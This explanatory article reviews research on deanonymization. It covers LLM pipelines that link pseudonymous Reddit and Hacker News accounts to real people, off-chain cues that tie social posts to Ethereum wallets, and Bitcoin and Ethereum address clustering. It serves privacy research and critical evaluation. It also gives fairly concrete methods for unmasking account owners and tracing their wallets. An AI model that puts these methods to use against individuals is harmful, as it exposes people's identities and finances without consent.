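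In the experiment with older and newer comments, a tournament ranked the proposed matches. An LLM compared two matches at a time and judged which was more plausible. Each match had a rating, like a chess player's, that rose when it won a comparison and fell when it lost. Each round paired matches with similar ratings, because comparing an excellent match with a hopeless one reveals little. The tournament took 15 rounds of about 2,500 comparisons, or about 37,500 in total, whereas comparing every match with every other would have taken about 12.5 million.

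A tournament needs a large batch of targets, so it's no use to someone who wants to unmask a single account. It also doesn't always help. When Lermen and colleagues tried it on the film matches, its recall at 90% precision was less than half that of the confidence scores. They point out that the tournament used a much weaker LLM than the checking step.

A real attacker would also not know which guesses were correct. The researchers did, so they could see where precision fell to 90%. An attacker would have to set the cut-off using accounts with known owners and hope that it held for the rest.

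Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, had agents try to identify real people from 822 synthetic interviews based on public information about them. For the six strongest set-ups, keeping only the names that the agent itself labelled high or very high confidence raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%. But the labels didn't mean the same thing for every LLM. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, names labelled very high confidence were right 97% of the time, but those labelled high confidence were right only 44% of the time. An attacker who switched to a new LLM and kept the old cut-off could end up with far more wrong names than expected.

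### LinkedIn profiles and Hacker News accounts

In the LinkedIn experiment, the attacker starts with a named person and looks for their pseudonymous account, as a suspicious employer might. All 987 people had an account among the 89,000 candidates. The main Reddit tests also always included the correct match in the candidate pool, which a real attacker couldn't count on.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | At 98% | At 99% |
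|---|---|---|---|
| Classical (Netflix-style) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search only | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
| With reasoning, low effort | 55.0% | 44.8% | 36.0% |
| With reasoning, high effort | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

The classical method ranked the right account first for 5.1% of the people, but it couldn't reliably separate correct matches from wrong ones, so at 90% precision it identified only one of the 987 people. Search alone has the same problem to a lesser degree, losing most of its recall when the attacker requires near certainty. High reasoning effort makes no difference at 90% precision but clearly helps at 99%, so it mainly benefits an attacker for whom naming the wrong person would have serious consequences.

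The preprint gives two conflicting values for its most impressive result. Its results table reports 45.1% recall at 99% precision, but its text reports 33.0% for what appears to be the same test, with no explanation. The lower figure falls outside the table's margin of error, 42.1% to 48.2%. At 99% precision, though, the result depends on very few mistakes. Recall of 45% means about 445 correct matches and only four wrong ones, so one or two more errors near the top of the list could lower the figure substantially. The two numbers may also come from different runs. The safest conclusion is that the pipeline found between a third and a half of these people with almost no false matches.

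### Film fans on Reddit

The film experiment was the fairest comparison with the Netflix attack, because both methods used the same extracted lists of films, ratings and dates. For each of the 9,781 users, the attacker had to match comments from the largest film community with the same person's comments from the smaller ones, all written in 2024.

Recall was 8.5% at 90% precision and 2.8% at 99%, much lower than for LinkedIn, mainly because the two halves had so little in common. Users mentioned an average of 2.5 of the same films in both halves, and for 48% of users only one film appeared in both.

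| Films mentioned on both sides | Users | Recall at 90% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 8.4% |
| 5–9 | 1,118 | 23.2% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% |

Nearly half of the people who had discussed ten or more of the same films were identifiable from their taste in films alone. This may be partly because they wrote more in general, which would have given the LLM longer reviews as well as more titles to compare. The researchers also left out anyone with no film in common, so recall for everyone who posts in both places would be below 8.5%.

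The experiment is a reasonable model for a pseudonymous account that sticks to one subject. If someone discusses tokens under a pseudonym and mentions one of them once under their own name, the two accounts would probably be about as hard to match as those of users with one film in common. They would be much easier to match if both gave the same opinions about a dozen small tokens.

### Older and newer Reddit comments

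The third experiment simulates a person abandoning an account and later opening a new one. Lermen and colleagues chose Reddit users with at least three years of activity and 200 comments. They split each user's history into two halves of at least 100 comments each, separated by a year, which kept the halves from covering the same events. The 10,000 candidates were the newer halves of the histories of the 5,000 targets and 5,000 other people.

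| Steps used | Recall at 90% precision | At 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Classical (communities in common) | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Extract and search | 38.3% | 16.0% |
| Plus choosing from the shortlist | 47.8% | 20.3% |
| Plus the tournament | 67.3% | 38.4% |

The tournament improved the results more than the choosing step did. It left the guesses unchanged but ranked them better, so the attacker could accept many more before making too many errors.

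The conditions favoured matching because the users had written a lot, posted on the same site both times, and had no reason to hide the connection. Someone who opens a second account to get away from the first might avoid their old subjects, and the experiment can't show how much that would help prevent a match.

The 68% in the preprint's abstract is the best of three very different results. It most likely comes from this experiment, though Lermen and colleagues don't say so and the experiment's 67.3% rounds to 67%. The LinkedIn experiment reached 68.3%, but only after the researchers cut the pool to 1,000 candidates. The conference abstract of *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* includes neither this experiment nor a recall figure, which suggests that the two were added at the same time.

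### Larger pools of candidates

A bigger pool makes the task harder because it contains more people who resemble the target. Lermen and colleagues measured this by rerunning the LinkedIn experiment on smaller samples of the Hacker News accounts. They then fitted a line to the results, where N is the number of candidates:

$$\text{recall (\%)} = 98.35 - 8.88\,\log_{10} N$$

Each tenfold increase in the candidate pool therefore lowers the result by about nine percentage points. For 10,000 candidates, the line gives 98.35 − 8.88 × 4 = 62.8%, close to the measured 63.2%. The figures below are for 90% precision.

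| Candidates | With reasoning | Search only | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.0% | 80.0% | Measured |
| 100 | 82.0% | 74.0% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 68.3% | 47.6% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 40.3% | Measured |
| 30,000 | 59.0% | 35.1% | Measured |
| 89,000 | 55.2% | 26.6% | Measured |
| 1 million | 45.1% | 12.1% | Extrapolated |
| 10 million | 36.2% | 0% | Extrapolated |
| 100 million | 27.4% | 0% | Extrapolated |

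The same exercise with the older and newer Reddit comments gave an estimated recall of about 35% for a million candidates. This estimate is also extrapolated, from pools of at most 10,000.

The measured results are impressive, since the attacker lost only 13 points when the pool grew almost 90 times larger. The last row is much weaker evidence, because it describes a pool more than a thousand times larger than any the researchers tested. The line could bend downwards if very similar accounts began to displace the right one from a shortlist of 100. It could also flatten, because most people in a much larger pool wouldn't be programmers and would be easy to rule out.

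Attackers can also narrow the pool of candidates. Someone looking for the owner of a crypto account could start with people who discuss crypto under their own names. If that cut the pool from a million to 10,000, the line suggests that recall would rise from 45% to 63%, provided the true owner was still in it.

### Whether the LLMs remembered the answers

Most LLMs were probably trained on both Hacker News and Reddit. The researchers removed the LinkedIn links from their copies of the Hacker News biographies, but the originals were public and may have been in the training data. An LLM might then have recalled who some of the people were instead of working it out.

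Lermen and colleagues take this objection seriously but can't settle it, because AI companies rarely disclose their training data. They argue that memory can't explain all the results, since more reasoning effort improved them. They also suspect that LinkedIn profiles weren't in the training data. They add that the threat would be just as real if memory contributed, because attackers can use the same LLMs and many social media sites are in the training data.

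The argument from reasoning effort is fairly weak, because an LLM that reasons for longer may also recall more from its training data. Wen and Li found that memory can matter a great deal in a related task. Without web search, three LLMs that anyone can download named the right person for 15% to 28% of the interviews. The people in that study had answered questions publicly on Reddit and linked to their own web pages, so LLMs were more likely to have memorized facts about them than about an ordinary forum user. The pipeline also uses LLMs only to judge whether two profiles match, never to name a person, which leaves less room for memory to help.

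Even if memorization accounts for much of the recall, the threat is equally real for people whose old posts are already in the training data. But someone who opens a new account or writes only in a private chat group would then be safer than the experiments suggest, because an LLM can't have memorized those posts.

A cleaner test would use only posts written after the LLM's training ended, though the LLM may still have learned an author's habits from older work. That could be how Claude Opus 4.7 recognized the journalist Kelsey Piper from unpublished text, as she reports in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*.

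## How posts on social media point to a wallet address

The agent in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* found the person behind an account. An attacker who does the same still needs that person's wallet address. If the person hasn't published it, the attacker has to rely on off-chain cues, such as posts about trades.

### People who publish an address

Owners are easiest to find when they have posted an address themselves, perhaps to collect donations or enter a giveaway. In *When A Small Leak Sinks A Great Ship*, Al Jawaheri, Al Sabah and colleagues (2018) searched five billion tweets and a million pages of BitcoinTalk, a forum for Bitcoin users. Bitcoin addresses were rare on Twitter, where they found about 4,200, or one for every 1.2 million tweets. Addresses were far more common on the forum, where they found 41,000, or one for every 24 pages.

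The study also showed that a donation address can reveal which websites its owner has paid. The researchers collected 88 addresses belonging to Tor hidden services, which are websites reached through the Tor anonymity network. Suppose Alice asks for donations on Twitter and later spends some of the money at a hidden service. The ledger records a payment from her address to the service's address, so anyone who has found both addresses can connect her Twitter account to the service, even years later. After using address clustering to find more of each user's addresses, the researchers linked 125 users to 20 services, including WikiLeaks and the drug market Silk Road. One user linked to Silk Road was a teenager whose social media accounts showed their real identity.

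Ethereum users can register a readable name, such as alice.eth, with the Ethereum Name Service (ENS), and anyone can look up the address behind it. *Blockchain is Watching You* (Béres, Seres and colleagues, 2020) reports 890 ENS names found in Twitter profiles. The ledger showed that some of the addresses had transactions with gambling and adult services, which their owners may not have wanted linked to their Twitter accounts.

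People don't always choose an ENS name as a public identity. *Ethereum Name Service* (2021) counted 107,617 addresses that had ever used the system. Apps have since started giving names to their users, and ENS Labs, which develops the service, reported in autumn 2026 that one app, World, had issued more than 18 million in about two years. Such a name helps an attacker only if its owner uses it elsewhere or shows it in a profile.

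Even then, a name in a profile proves little, because anyone can type someone else's name. Public lists with stricter checks provide better evidence. Owners must prove cryptographically that they control an address to join Sybil-List, which the crypto exchange Uniswap maintains. *Understanding Blockchain Governance* (2023) took the addresses of 2,783 identified users from this list.

Some platforms publish the link between a user's account and wallet. *Beyond Single-Tokenomics* (2025) found that 574,829 accounts, or 64%, on Farcaster, a social network built around crypto, had at least one wallet attached. Some users had added the wallet themselves, while others had received it from the platform. In August 2023, a pseudonymous developer published a list that tied the wallet addresses of over 101,000 users of the social app friend.tech to their Twitter usernames, according to The Block's *Scraped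 data of 101,000 friend.tech users links their wallet addresses* (2023). The crypto news site Unchained reported that friend.tech said nobody had leaked anything, because the information was already available through its public interface.

### How few addresses have a public label

Most addresses still have no known owner. *On Fairness Concerns in the Blockchain Ecosystem* (Messias Peixoto Afonso, 2023) combined Sybil-List with the labels on Etherscan, a website that displays Ethereum's ledger, to find out who controlled Compound, a lending application whose COMP tokens give holders a vote. The first row below comes from *Understanding Blockchain Governance* and uses only Etherscan's labels.

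| Addresses | Total | With a known owner | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest holders of ether | 10,000 | 290 | 2.9% |
| Holders of COMP | 210,598 | 265 | 0.13% |
| Voters on Compound proposals | 3,335 | 114 | 3.4% |
| Creators of Compound proposals | 33 | 17 | 52% |

People who propose changes to Compound are campaigning for votes, so they have a reason to identify themselves that ordinary token holders lack. Only about one holder in 800 has a label.

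Labels are more common among the richest addresses. *Modern Portfolio Theory in the Crypto-Wilderness* (2026) looked up the richest 0.1% of Ethereum addresses in a database of labels and found at least one label for 23% of them on average. Many of the labelled addresses belonged to exchanges or to software that holds pooled funds rather than to individuals, and only about 3% of the richest addresses were in the category "user".

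These figures cover only public sources. Commercial crypto-tracing companies have private databases, so they have probably identified more owners than the table suggests. But an attacker who relies on public labels will usually find nothing and have to look for indirect clues.

### Clues about trades and balances

In *Pseudonymity at Risk*, Smirnov, Schmid and Victor (2026) measured how far such clues could narrow the search on Ethereum. Victor works at TRM Labs, which sells blockchain analysis, so he has both professional experience of tracing wallets and a commercial interest in the subject.

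The researchers divide off-chain cues into two classes. Transaction cues, such as "I just swapped some ether", describe one event through details like its time, token, amount, fee or the application involved. Account cues, such as "I've been using Ethereum since 2017", describe an address over its whole history, including when it was first active, which tokens it has held and how much it contains.

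A cue is more useful when it is unusual, exact and believable. A transfer of 1.502 ether narrows the search more than a transfer of 1 ether, because many people send round amounts. A precise time is more useful than "last week", and a company's leaked records are more reliable than a boast on Twitter.

The trade also has to appear on the ledger under the user's own address. When someone buys ether on an exchange such as Coinbase and leaves it there, the exchange normally records the purchase only in its own accounts. Even an accurate post about the purchase won't lead to an address the buyer controls. Many people trade this way, and their posts could lead an attacker to search for a transaction that isn't on the ledger.

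### Three ways to match clues to addresses

The simplest way to match cues is by intersection. For each cue, the attacker lists every address that fits, then keeps only the addresses that are on every list. If one cue is wrong, this usually removes the real owner's address.

A weighted score is more forgiving. Each address earns points for every cue it fits, with more points for the cues that the attacker trusts most, and the attacker ranks the addresses by their totals. Proximity matching goes a step further by giving partial credit for a near miss:

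$$\text{Score}(e)=\sum_i w_i\,\text{Sim}_i(e)$$

Here, e is a candidate address, w_i is the weight of cue i, and Sim_i(e) is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how closely the address fits cue i.

Smirnov and colleagues illustrate this with a post whose author started a year ago, kept buying a token called LINK and added close to 1,000 units last week. The post contains four cues, and they give each a weight:

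- The address has transferred LINK (0.4).
- The amount was about 1,000 (0.25). An amount within 10% of that scores 1, and one within 50% scores 0.5.
- The transfer took place a week before the post (0.2). A transfer within a day of that date scores 1, and one within seven days scores 0.5.
- The address was first active a year ago (0.15). A start within three months of that scores 1, and one within six months scores 0.5.

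They then score five made-up candidates, with each cue's similarity in brackets:

| Candidate | Transferred LINK | Amount | Distance from expected date | First active | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes (1) | 1,020 (1) | 1 day (1) | 11 months ago (1) | 1.000 |
| 2 | Yes (1) | 1,400 (0.5) | 0 days (1) | 12 months ago (1) | 0.875 |
| 3 | Yes (1) | 980 (1) | 5 days (0.5) | 15 months ago (1) | 0.900 |
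| 4 | Yes (1) | 600 (0.5) | 2 days (0.5) | 24 months ago (0) | 0.625 |
| 5 | No (0) | 1,000 (1) | 0 days (1) | 12 months ago (1) | 0.600 |

For example, candidate 2 scores 0.4 + (0.25 × 0.5) + 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.875. Candidate 1 ranks first. A strict intersection would have returned no address, because the only one with exactly 1,000 units on the right day is candidate 5, which never transacted in LINK.

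Candidate 5 also shows a weakness in the scoring. Its 1,000 units must have been of some other token, so the amount and date are unrelated to the trade in the post. It still gets full points for both, and its total is almost the same as that of candidate 4, which did transfer LINK. An attacker would do better to look for a single transaction that matches the token, amount and date.

Candidate 1's lead is also small. Narayanan and Shmatikov's attack on the Netflix data accepted a match only if the two highest scores were at least 1.5 standard deviations apart. Here they differ by 0.1, and the standard deviation of the five scores is about 0.16, so they are only about 0.6 standard deviations apart. Under that rule, the attacker should not name anyone. The post fits candidate 1 best, but candidates 2 and 3 are also quite plausible because people round amounts and are vague about dates.

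### Measuring a clue in bits

To compare cues, Smirnov and colleagues used strict intersection and counted the addresses that remained. They started with the 216,376,711 Ethereum accounts that had ever been active by the end of 2024. An account here means an address that a user controls, as opposed to one that belongs to a program running on the blockchain. If a cue reduces N accounts to k, its information gain is

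$$IG=\log_2\left(\frac{N}{k}\right)$$

The result is measured in bits, and each bit halves the number of candidates. Singling out one account among 216 million takes log₂(216,376,711) = 27.69 bits.

The table shows the average gain from some single cues. The right-hand column converts each average back into a number of accounts.

| What the attacker knows | Bits | Accounts left |
|---|---|---|
| Month of a transaction | 5.79 | 3.9 million |
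| Day of a transaction | 9.82 | 240,000 |
| Hour of a transaction | 13.91 | 14,000 |
| Transfer of a common token (over 100,000 users) | 8.36 | 660,000 |
| Transfer of an uncommon token (10,000–100,000 users) | 13.07 | 25,000 |
| Transfer of a rare token (5,000–10,000 users) | 14.93 | 6,900 |
| Exact amount of a transfer | 24.66 | 8 |

Most of these cues leave thousands of candidates. The exact amount is by far the strongest cue and identifies a single account 70% of the time. Its average of 24.66 bits is misleading, because the other 30% of amounts must typically leave about 1,100 candidates to produce that average. An amount with many decimal places is often unique, whereas 100 units of a popular token could have come from many people.

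### Adding clues together

When two cues are independent, their bits add up. The day of an account's first transaction provides 11.20 bits on average, which leaves about 92,000 accounts. Suppose the attacker also knows the first two characters of the address, perhaps from a badly cropped screenshot. Each character in an Ethereum address has 16 possible values, so two characters have 256 combinations, all about equally likely, and knowing them provides another 8 bits. The total is 19.20 bits, which leaves about 359 accounts (92,000 / 256).

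Other cues overlap. Smirnov and colleagues measure this by adding the gains from two separate cues and subtracting what the two provide together:

$$\text{Overlap}=IG_0+IG_1-IG_{\text{joint}}=\log_2\left(\frac{N\,k_{\cap}}{k_0\,k_1}\right)$$

Here k₀ and k₁ are the numbers of accounts that fit each cue, and k∩ is the number that fit both. A positive result means the second cue partly repeats the first.

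For example, knowing that an account has published a program on the blockchain gives an attacker 8.10 bits of information, and knowing that it has made at least ten transactions gives 3.41. If the two cues were independent, they would give 11.51 bits together, but they give only 8.88. This is because about 58% of accounts that have published a program have also made at least ten transactions, compared with about 9% of all accounts. An attacker who already knows about the program therefore gains only 0.78 bits from the transactions.

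The same thing happens with tokens people tend to use together, such as the dollar-linked USDT and USDC. An attacker therefore learns more from different kinds of information, such as a date, a token and part of an address, than from several facts about the same habit.

The results for pairs are approximate because the researchers combined cues at random instead of taking both from one real account. When they paired a first day with another day of activity, about half of the combinations fitted no account, probably because the "first" day often came after the other one. The researchers left these combinations out of the average.

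### How often clues identify one account

The most revealing cue is part of the address itself. Wallets and ledger websites often shorten an address to its first and last few characters, and some users post it in that form, perhaps thinking this hides the full address. Smirnov and colleagues found that the first four and last four characters identify 99.8% of accounts.

That figure is somewhat too high because the researchers calculated it from a 1% sample to save computation. In a sample of about 2 million addresses, two hardly ever share eight characters. Eight characters have about 4.3 billion possible combinations, so if addresses are spread evenly among them, about 95% of the full 216 million would have a combination that no other address shares. An attacker would still find the right address almost every time, and in most of the remaining cases would have only two to choose from.

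The researchers also tested how quickly weak cues of the same kind add up. In one test, the attacker knows several dates in 2024 when the target sent a transaction. In the other, the attacker knows several tokens, each with more than 50,000 users, that the target has sent at least once.

| Number known | Candidates left (dates) | Identified (dates) | Candidates left (tokens) | Identified (tokens) |
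|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361,082 | 0% | 268,407 | 0% |
| 2 | 14,082 | 0% | 2,068 | 5.2% |
| 5 | 84 | 0% | 30 | 25.5% |
| 7 | 10 | 1.7% | 11 | 39.3% |
| 10 | 2.1 | 59.2% | 3.6 | 52.2% |

Ten dates or ten common tokens identify the account more than half the time. With two to eight of either, tokens identify more accounts than dates do. Five tokens identify a quarter of the accounts, while five dates identify none, probably because some combinations of popular tokens are very unusual.

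Four known tokens were enough to identify 27.5% of accounts, slightly more than with five. An extra true fact can't make an account harder to identify, so the researchers must have tested different accounts at each step, and probably not very many. The 52.2% figure is therefore best read as "about half".

Both tests also apply only to fairly active people. Someone who has sent only three different tokens can't reveal ten, and someone who trades twice a year has few dates to reveal. The test that used dates also excluded accounts with more than 250 transactions in 2024, because many of them belong to bots and exchanges. The most exposed user is therefore someone who trades regularly by hand and posts about it.

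### The Celsius disclosure

In October 2022, bankruptcy documents from Celsius Network, a crypto lending company, made customers' transaction records public. The records gave each customer's name and the dates, tokens and exact amounts of their deposits and withdrawals. Wallet addresses and times of day had been removed, but Reddit users quickly realized that the amounts could be used to find the addresses.

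Smirnov and colleagues simulated this attack without using the real documents, for ethical reasons. They used the ledger to find token deposits to 11 known Celsius addresses, then counted how many of the depositing accounts matched each set of details.

| What the attacker knows about a deposit | Candidates left | Identified |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 723 | 0.01% |
| Token | 1,349 | 0.09% |
| Day and token | 52 | 0.60% |
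| Exact amount | 1.39 | 74.98% |
| Exact amount and token | 1.33 | 76.82% |
| Exact amount and day | 1.14 | 84.83% |
| Exact amount, day and token | 1.13 | 85.68% |

Most of the result comes from the exact amount. Adding the day raises the result by ten percentage points, and adding the token as well makes almost no difference. Heavily rounding the amounts in the documents would have protected the customers much better than removing the addresses did.

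A leak like this is more dangerous than a tweet because it contains exact details from a company's records, already attached to a legal name, so the attacker doesn't need to identify an account first. An attacker could also compare several transactions by the same customer, whereas the simulation used one at a time.

But the 85.7% measures how often only one address remained, and nobody checked whether that address belonged to the customer. Some customers probably sent their deposits to Celsius directly from an account at another exchange. The matching address would then belong to that exchange, so finding it wouldn't help the attacker. The simulation also covered only tokens issued on Ethereum, so it doesn't show how well the attack would work for bitcoin deposits.

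### Finding clues with an LLM

An LLM can search millions of posts for cues like these, which nobody could do by hand. Smirnov and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to search 10,000 randomly chosen tweets about crypto for the cue types on their list. The model extracted each cue, grouped those that seemed to concern the same transaction or account, and assessed how believable they were.

Of the tweets, 2,381 (23.81%) contained at least one cue, and those tweets averaged 3.63 cues each. Nearly half of the cues concerned which token someone held, used or transferred. Full addresses and exact balances were much rarer.

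The figure of a quarter may not hold for crypto posts in general, because every tweet in the collection contained a cashtag, a ticker symbol such as $ETH, and so mentioned an asset. The researchers also didn't remove spam, scams or posts by bots, which may describe trades that never happened. Many of the cues would have been weak, since a statement such as "I hold ETH" excludes very few active users.

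They tested the LLM on two sets of 300 posts:

| Posts | Correct on whether a post has a cue | Found every type of cue in a post |
|---|---|---|
| Written by an LLM | 99.0% | 86.0% |
| Real tweets, labelled by hand | 88.3% | 30.4% |

The 30.4% represents seven tweets out of 23, and those 23 appear to be all the tweets in which a person had found a cue. If so, fewer than 8% of the real tweets contained one, and a program that always answered "no cue" would have been right 92% of the time, compared with 88.3% for Gemini. The estimate of 23.81% could then be about three times too high.

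The human labels had errors too. When the researchers rechecked them, they found that people had missed some valid cues that the LLM had caught. People had also assumed that someone who praised a token owned it, and that a token common on Ethereum had been traded there, while the LLM required explicit evidence. So the true share of tweets with a cue may lie between the two estimates.

The second column matters more to an attacker, because a missed cue can leave thousands of extra candidates and an invented one can rule out the real owner. Newer LLMs would probably do better, since Gemini 2.5 Pro found every type of cue in 86% of the artificial posts, while the older, smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in only 55%. The researchers' program handled only text, but an attacker could also have an LLM read images, such as the screenshots in which people show balances and shortened addresses.

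### From real posts to real wallets

Smirnov and colleagues measured how often tweets contain cues and, separately, how well true cues identify an account. They didn't use cues from a real person's tweets to find that person's address. They measured the identification rates with facts read off the ledger, so every cue was true, whereas people on social media exaggerate their profits, misremember dates and sometimes lie.

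A false cue can make the search fail or lead the attacker to the wrong person's address. Suppose somebody claims to have bought 5,000 units of a rare token but bought only 500. If one other person did buy 5,000 that day, the attacker will find a single address that matches the claim but belongs to a stranger. An attacker who sees only that one remaining candidate can't tell that the match is wrong.

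The study also assumed that each person uses one address. If someone buys one token from a main wallet and another from a second wallet, then posts about both, neither address fits both posts. An intersection then eliminates both of that person's addresses and may again leave a stranger who bought both tokens. A weighted score would handle this better because each real address would still get some points, but the researchers didn't measure how well scoring works on a large scale.

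The findings may also be out of date because the tweets are from January 2020 to April 2021, a period that ended in a crypto boom. People may now post more carefully or in different places. The study didn't cover Telegram and Discord groups, where members discuss trades at length and could give away many more cues than on Twitter.

No later study seems to have linked real people to their wallets from indirect cues in their posts and then checked the answers. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey published in June 2026, groups machine-learning methods for identifying the source of a transaction by whether they rely on dealings with companies such as exchanges, patterns on the ledger, or leaks from the network that carries transactions. It has no group for methods that match what people post.

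*From Tokens to Ties* (2026) studied communities that trade NFTs, unique digital tokens often attached to artworks, and linked their wallets to public social media accounts. It used explicit disclosures, such as ENS names and wallets that users had declared, along with what it calls "triangulated digital footprints". That phrase suggests indirect matching, but without an error rate it's hard to know how reliable the matches are.

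The marketing start-up Addressable said it had matched 17 million wallet holders to Twitter accounts by comparing their interests on the blockchain with their interests on social media, according to Blockworks' *Matching Crypto Wallets to Twitter Accounts*. In a demonstration, its software matched 5,900 wallets that held a Bored Ape, a well-known NFT, to 5,100 Twitter accounts. The 17 million are about 3% of the roughly 500 million wallets in the company's database. The company gave no figure for how often its matches are right.

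Addressable's customers use the matches to show advertisements to groups of people and, the company says, never see whose wallet is whose. Even if a third of the matches were wrong, a campaign might still reach far more crypto users than an ordinary advertisement would. But an attacker looking for one particular person's wallet couldn't rely on matches with that error rate.

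## How one address leads to the owner's other addresses

A post about a trade might lead an attacker to a wallet holding only a few hundred dollars, while the owner keeps their savings elsewhere. The attacker can then use address clustering to find the owner's other addresses. As *Analysis of Input-Output Mappings in Coinjoin Transactions with Arbitrary Values* (2025) points out, identifying the owner of one address in a cluster identifies the owner of the whole cluster. The rules for building clusters depend on how a blockchain records payments, so Bitcoin and Ethereum need different rules.

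### Bitcoin addresses that spend together

A Bitcoin wallet holds separate coins of various sizes, each from an earlier payment, and a transaction has to spend a coin whole. If no coin is large enough for a payment, the wallet combines several. Any surplus returns to the payer as change, usually at a new address.

Suppose Alice has 0.6 bitcoin at address A and 0.5 at address B, and she pays a shop 1 bitcoin:

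| Coins spent | Coins created |
|---|---|
| 0.6 from A | 1.0 to the shop's address, S |
| 0.5 from B | 0.099 to a new address, C |

The missing 0.001 bitcoin is the transaction fee. Nobody can spend a coin without the secret number behind its address, so whoever made this payment probably controls both A and B. Researchers call this the multi-input rule. If Alice later receives another coin at B and spends it together with one from address D, D joins the cluster too.

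*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering* (2016) reports that this one rule can identify more than 69% of the addresses in the wallets of lightweight clients, programs that don't store the full ledger. The rule works well partly because people reuse addresses and wallets combine coins when they don't need to. The 69% figure seems to come from a 2015 study of 37,585 wallets, so it may not hold for newer software.

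### Finding the change

The multi-input rule can't add address C to the cluster, because C only received money. To add it, an investigator has to work out which of the two new coins was the payment and which was the change.

Two clues point to C. People often pay round amounts, and 1.0 is rounder than 0.099. Also, if the shop had charged only 0.099, Alice's wallet could have paid from A alone. Investigators can also look for an address that has never appeared before, or for one in the same format as the payer's addresses. They can also check how each coin is spent later, since different wallet programs leave slightly different technical traces.

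Such rules can easily be wrong. Suppose Alice has a single coin of 0.75 bitcoin and pays a shop 0.2493, plus a fee of 0.0007. Her change is then exactly 0.5. An analyst using the round-number rule would mistake the 0.5 for the payment and the 0.2493 for the change, and so add the shop's address to Alice's cluster.

Möser and Narayanan (2021), in *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin*, measured how well these rules work. This is hard because the ledger doesn't mark which address received the change, but owners often reveal it later. If Alice spends the coin at C together with one from A, the multi-input rule shows that C was hers, so C must have received the change from the earlier payment. They collected 35.26 million transactions whose change address was revealed this way.

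They then tested 26 rules on these transactions. Most were rarely wrong but found the change in only 10% to 30% of cases. At low error rates, a random forest, which is a statistical model that combines many decision trees, found twice as many change addresses as a simple vote among the rules. But the test transactions came from people who had combined their coins in a revealing way, so the rules may work less well on careful owners.

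A single public key can have several Bitcoin addresses in different formats, and the key becomes visible when its owner spends from one of them. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) describes KeyLinker, a method that then groups all the addresses derived from that key. This requires no guessing, so it can't merge two different keys by mistake, but it can't find addresses that the owner created from other keys.

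### When a cluster takes in strangers

The multi-input rule fails when several people build a transaction together. In a CoinJoin, Alice, Bob and Carol might each put in 0.1 bitcoin and, ignoring the fee, each receive 0.1 at a new address. Each signs only for their own coin, but the rule assigns all three input addresses to one owner. Investigators try to recognize these transactions and leave them out.

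Exchanges cause a different problem because they control the addresses where their customers deposit money and may spend from many of them at once. Applying the rule then correctly groups the addresses under one owner, but that owner is the exchange. An attacker who mistook the cluster for a customer's wallet would greatly overestimate the customer's wealth.

The early exchange Mt. Gox let customers upload the secret keys to their own addresses. According to Bitcoin Magazine, it then collected the coins from many customers' addresses in batches, which merged unrelated people's addresses into one giant cluster. Möser and Narayanan removed 370,000 transactions connected to that cluster from their data.

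A service can also trade through an account at another service. In *Tracing Transactions Across Cryptocurrency Ledgers* (2018), researchers made test trades with Changelly, which swaps one cryptocurrency for another, and once received coins from an address labelled as belonging to the exchange HitBTC. If Changelly was trading through an account at HitBTC, clustering would have treated the two companies as one owner. The researchers decided not to rely on the multi-input rule.

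Even a very low error rate can merge large clusters that belong to different owners. Suppose a change rule is wrong once in 1,000 transactions, and two big services make 5,000 payments to each other. The chance of at least one mistake is over 99%, and a single mistake would merge all of the two services' addresses into one cluster. Researchers call this cluster collapse. Möser and Narayanan found it even after setting a strict limit on errors, and had to add rules that blocked merges between clusters that often transacted with each other.

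A private owner's cluster is much smaller, so there are fewer chances for such a mistake. But a single false link to an exchange would make the cluster useless.

### Ethereum wallets that share a deposit address

An ordinary Ethereum payment has one sender and one receiver, and whatever the sender doesn't spend stays at the same address. The payment doesn't combine coins or produce change, so neither Bitcoin rule applies. Béres and colleagues still consider Ethereum's design worse for privacy than Bitcoin's, because it leads people to use the same few addresses for everything. Clustering on Ethereum matters mainly for owners who have deliberately split their money between wallets.

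Exchange deposits often link such owners' wallets. An exchange typically creates a deposit address for each customer and forwards whatever arrives there to its main wallet. Suppose Alice's public wallet sends 2 ether to address D, and D forwards nearly all of it to an exchange ten minutes later. Later, a wallet that Alice has never mentioned sends 5 ether to D. Both wallets probably belong to Alice, because the exchange created D for one customer.

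An attacker must first recognize D as a deposit address. *Tutela* (2022), an open-source tool that assesses Ethereum users' privacy, looks for addresses that receive a sum and soon pass on almost the same amount to a known exchange wallet. *Cryptocurrency Address Clustering and Labeling* (2020) reports that the main wallets of most exchanges have public labels, and it traces one deposit of about 175 ether to Binance in this way.

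Even when a deposit address is recognized correctly, the rule can link wallets that belong to different people, because anyone can send money to that address. If Bob repays a loan by sending ether straight to Alice's exchange account, the rule will treat Bob's wallet as hers. Tutela's developers therefore seem too optimistic when they argue that any uncertainty must come from recognizing deposit addresses.

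### Linking wallets by habit

Béres and colleagues tested whether an owner's habits could connect two wallets even if they never shared a deposit address or sent each other money. For known pairs, they used 129 Ethereum Name Service names that each had exactly two addresses. For each address in a pair, they ranked the others in a pool of 3,321 by similarity and checked how high its partner ranked.

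They compared three kinds of evidence:

- **Time of day.** People in Tokyo and New York tend to trade at different hours. Dividing the day into blocks of four to six hours worked best.
- **Fees.** Wallets usually offer a slow, an average and a fast option at different prices. The researchers compared what users paid with the network's average that day. This was the weakest clue, probably because few people change the settings.
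- **Position in the transaction graph.** This graph is a map of which addresses have dealt with which. The researchers gave each address an embedding that reflected its trading partners or its role on the map.

Analyzing the transaction graph worked best. Combining the two most successful of 12 ways to do this provided an average of 1.6 bits of information, which would shrink the anonymity set from 3,321 addresses to about 1,100. Singling out one address from the full set takes 11.7 bits. Results varied a lot, and some partner addresses ranked near the top, but habits alone usually couldn't identify the owner's other wallet.

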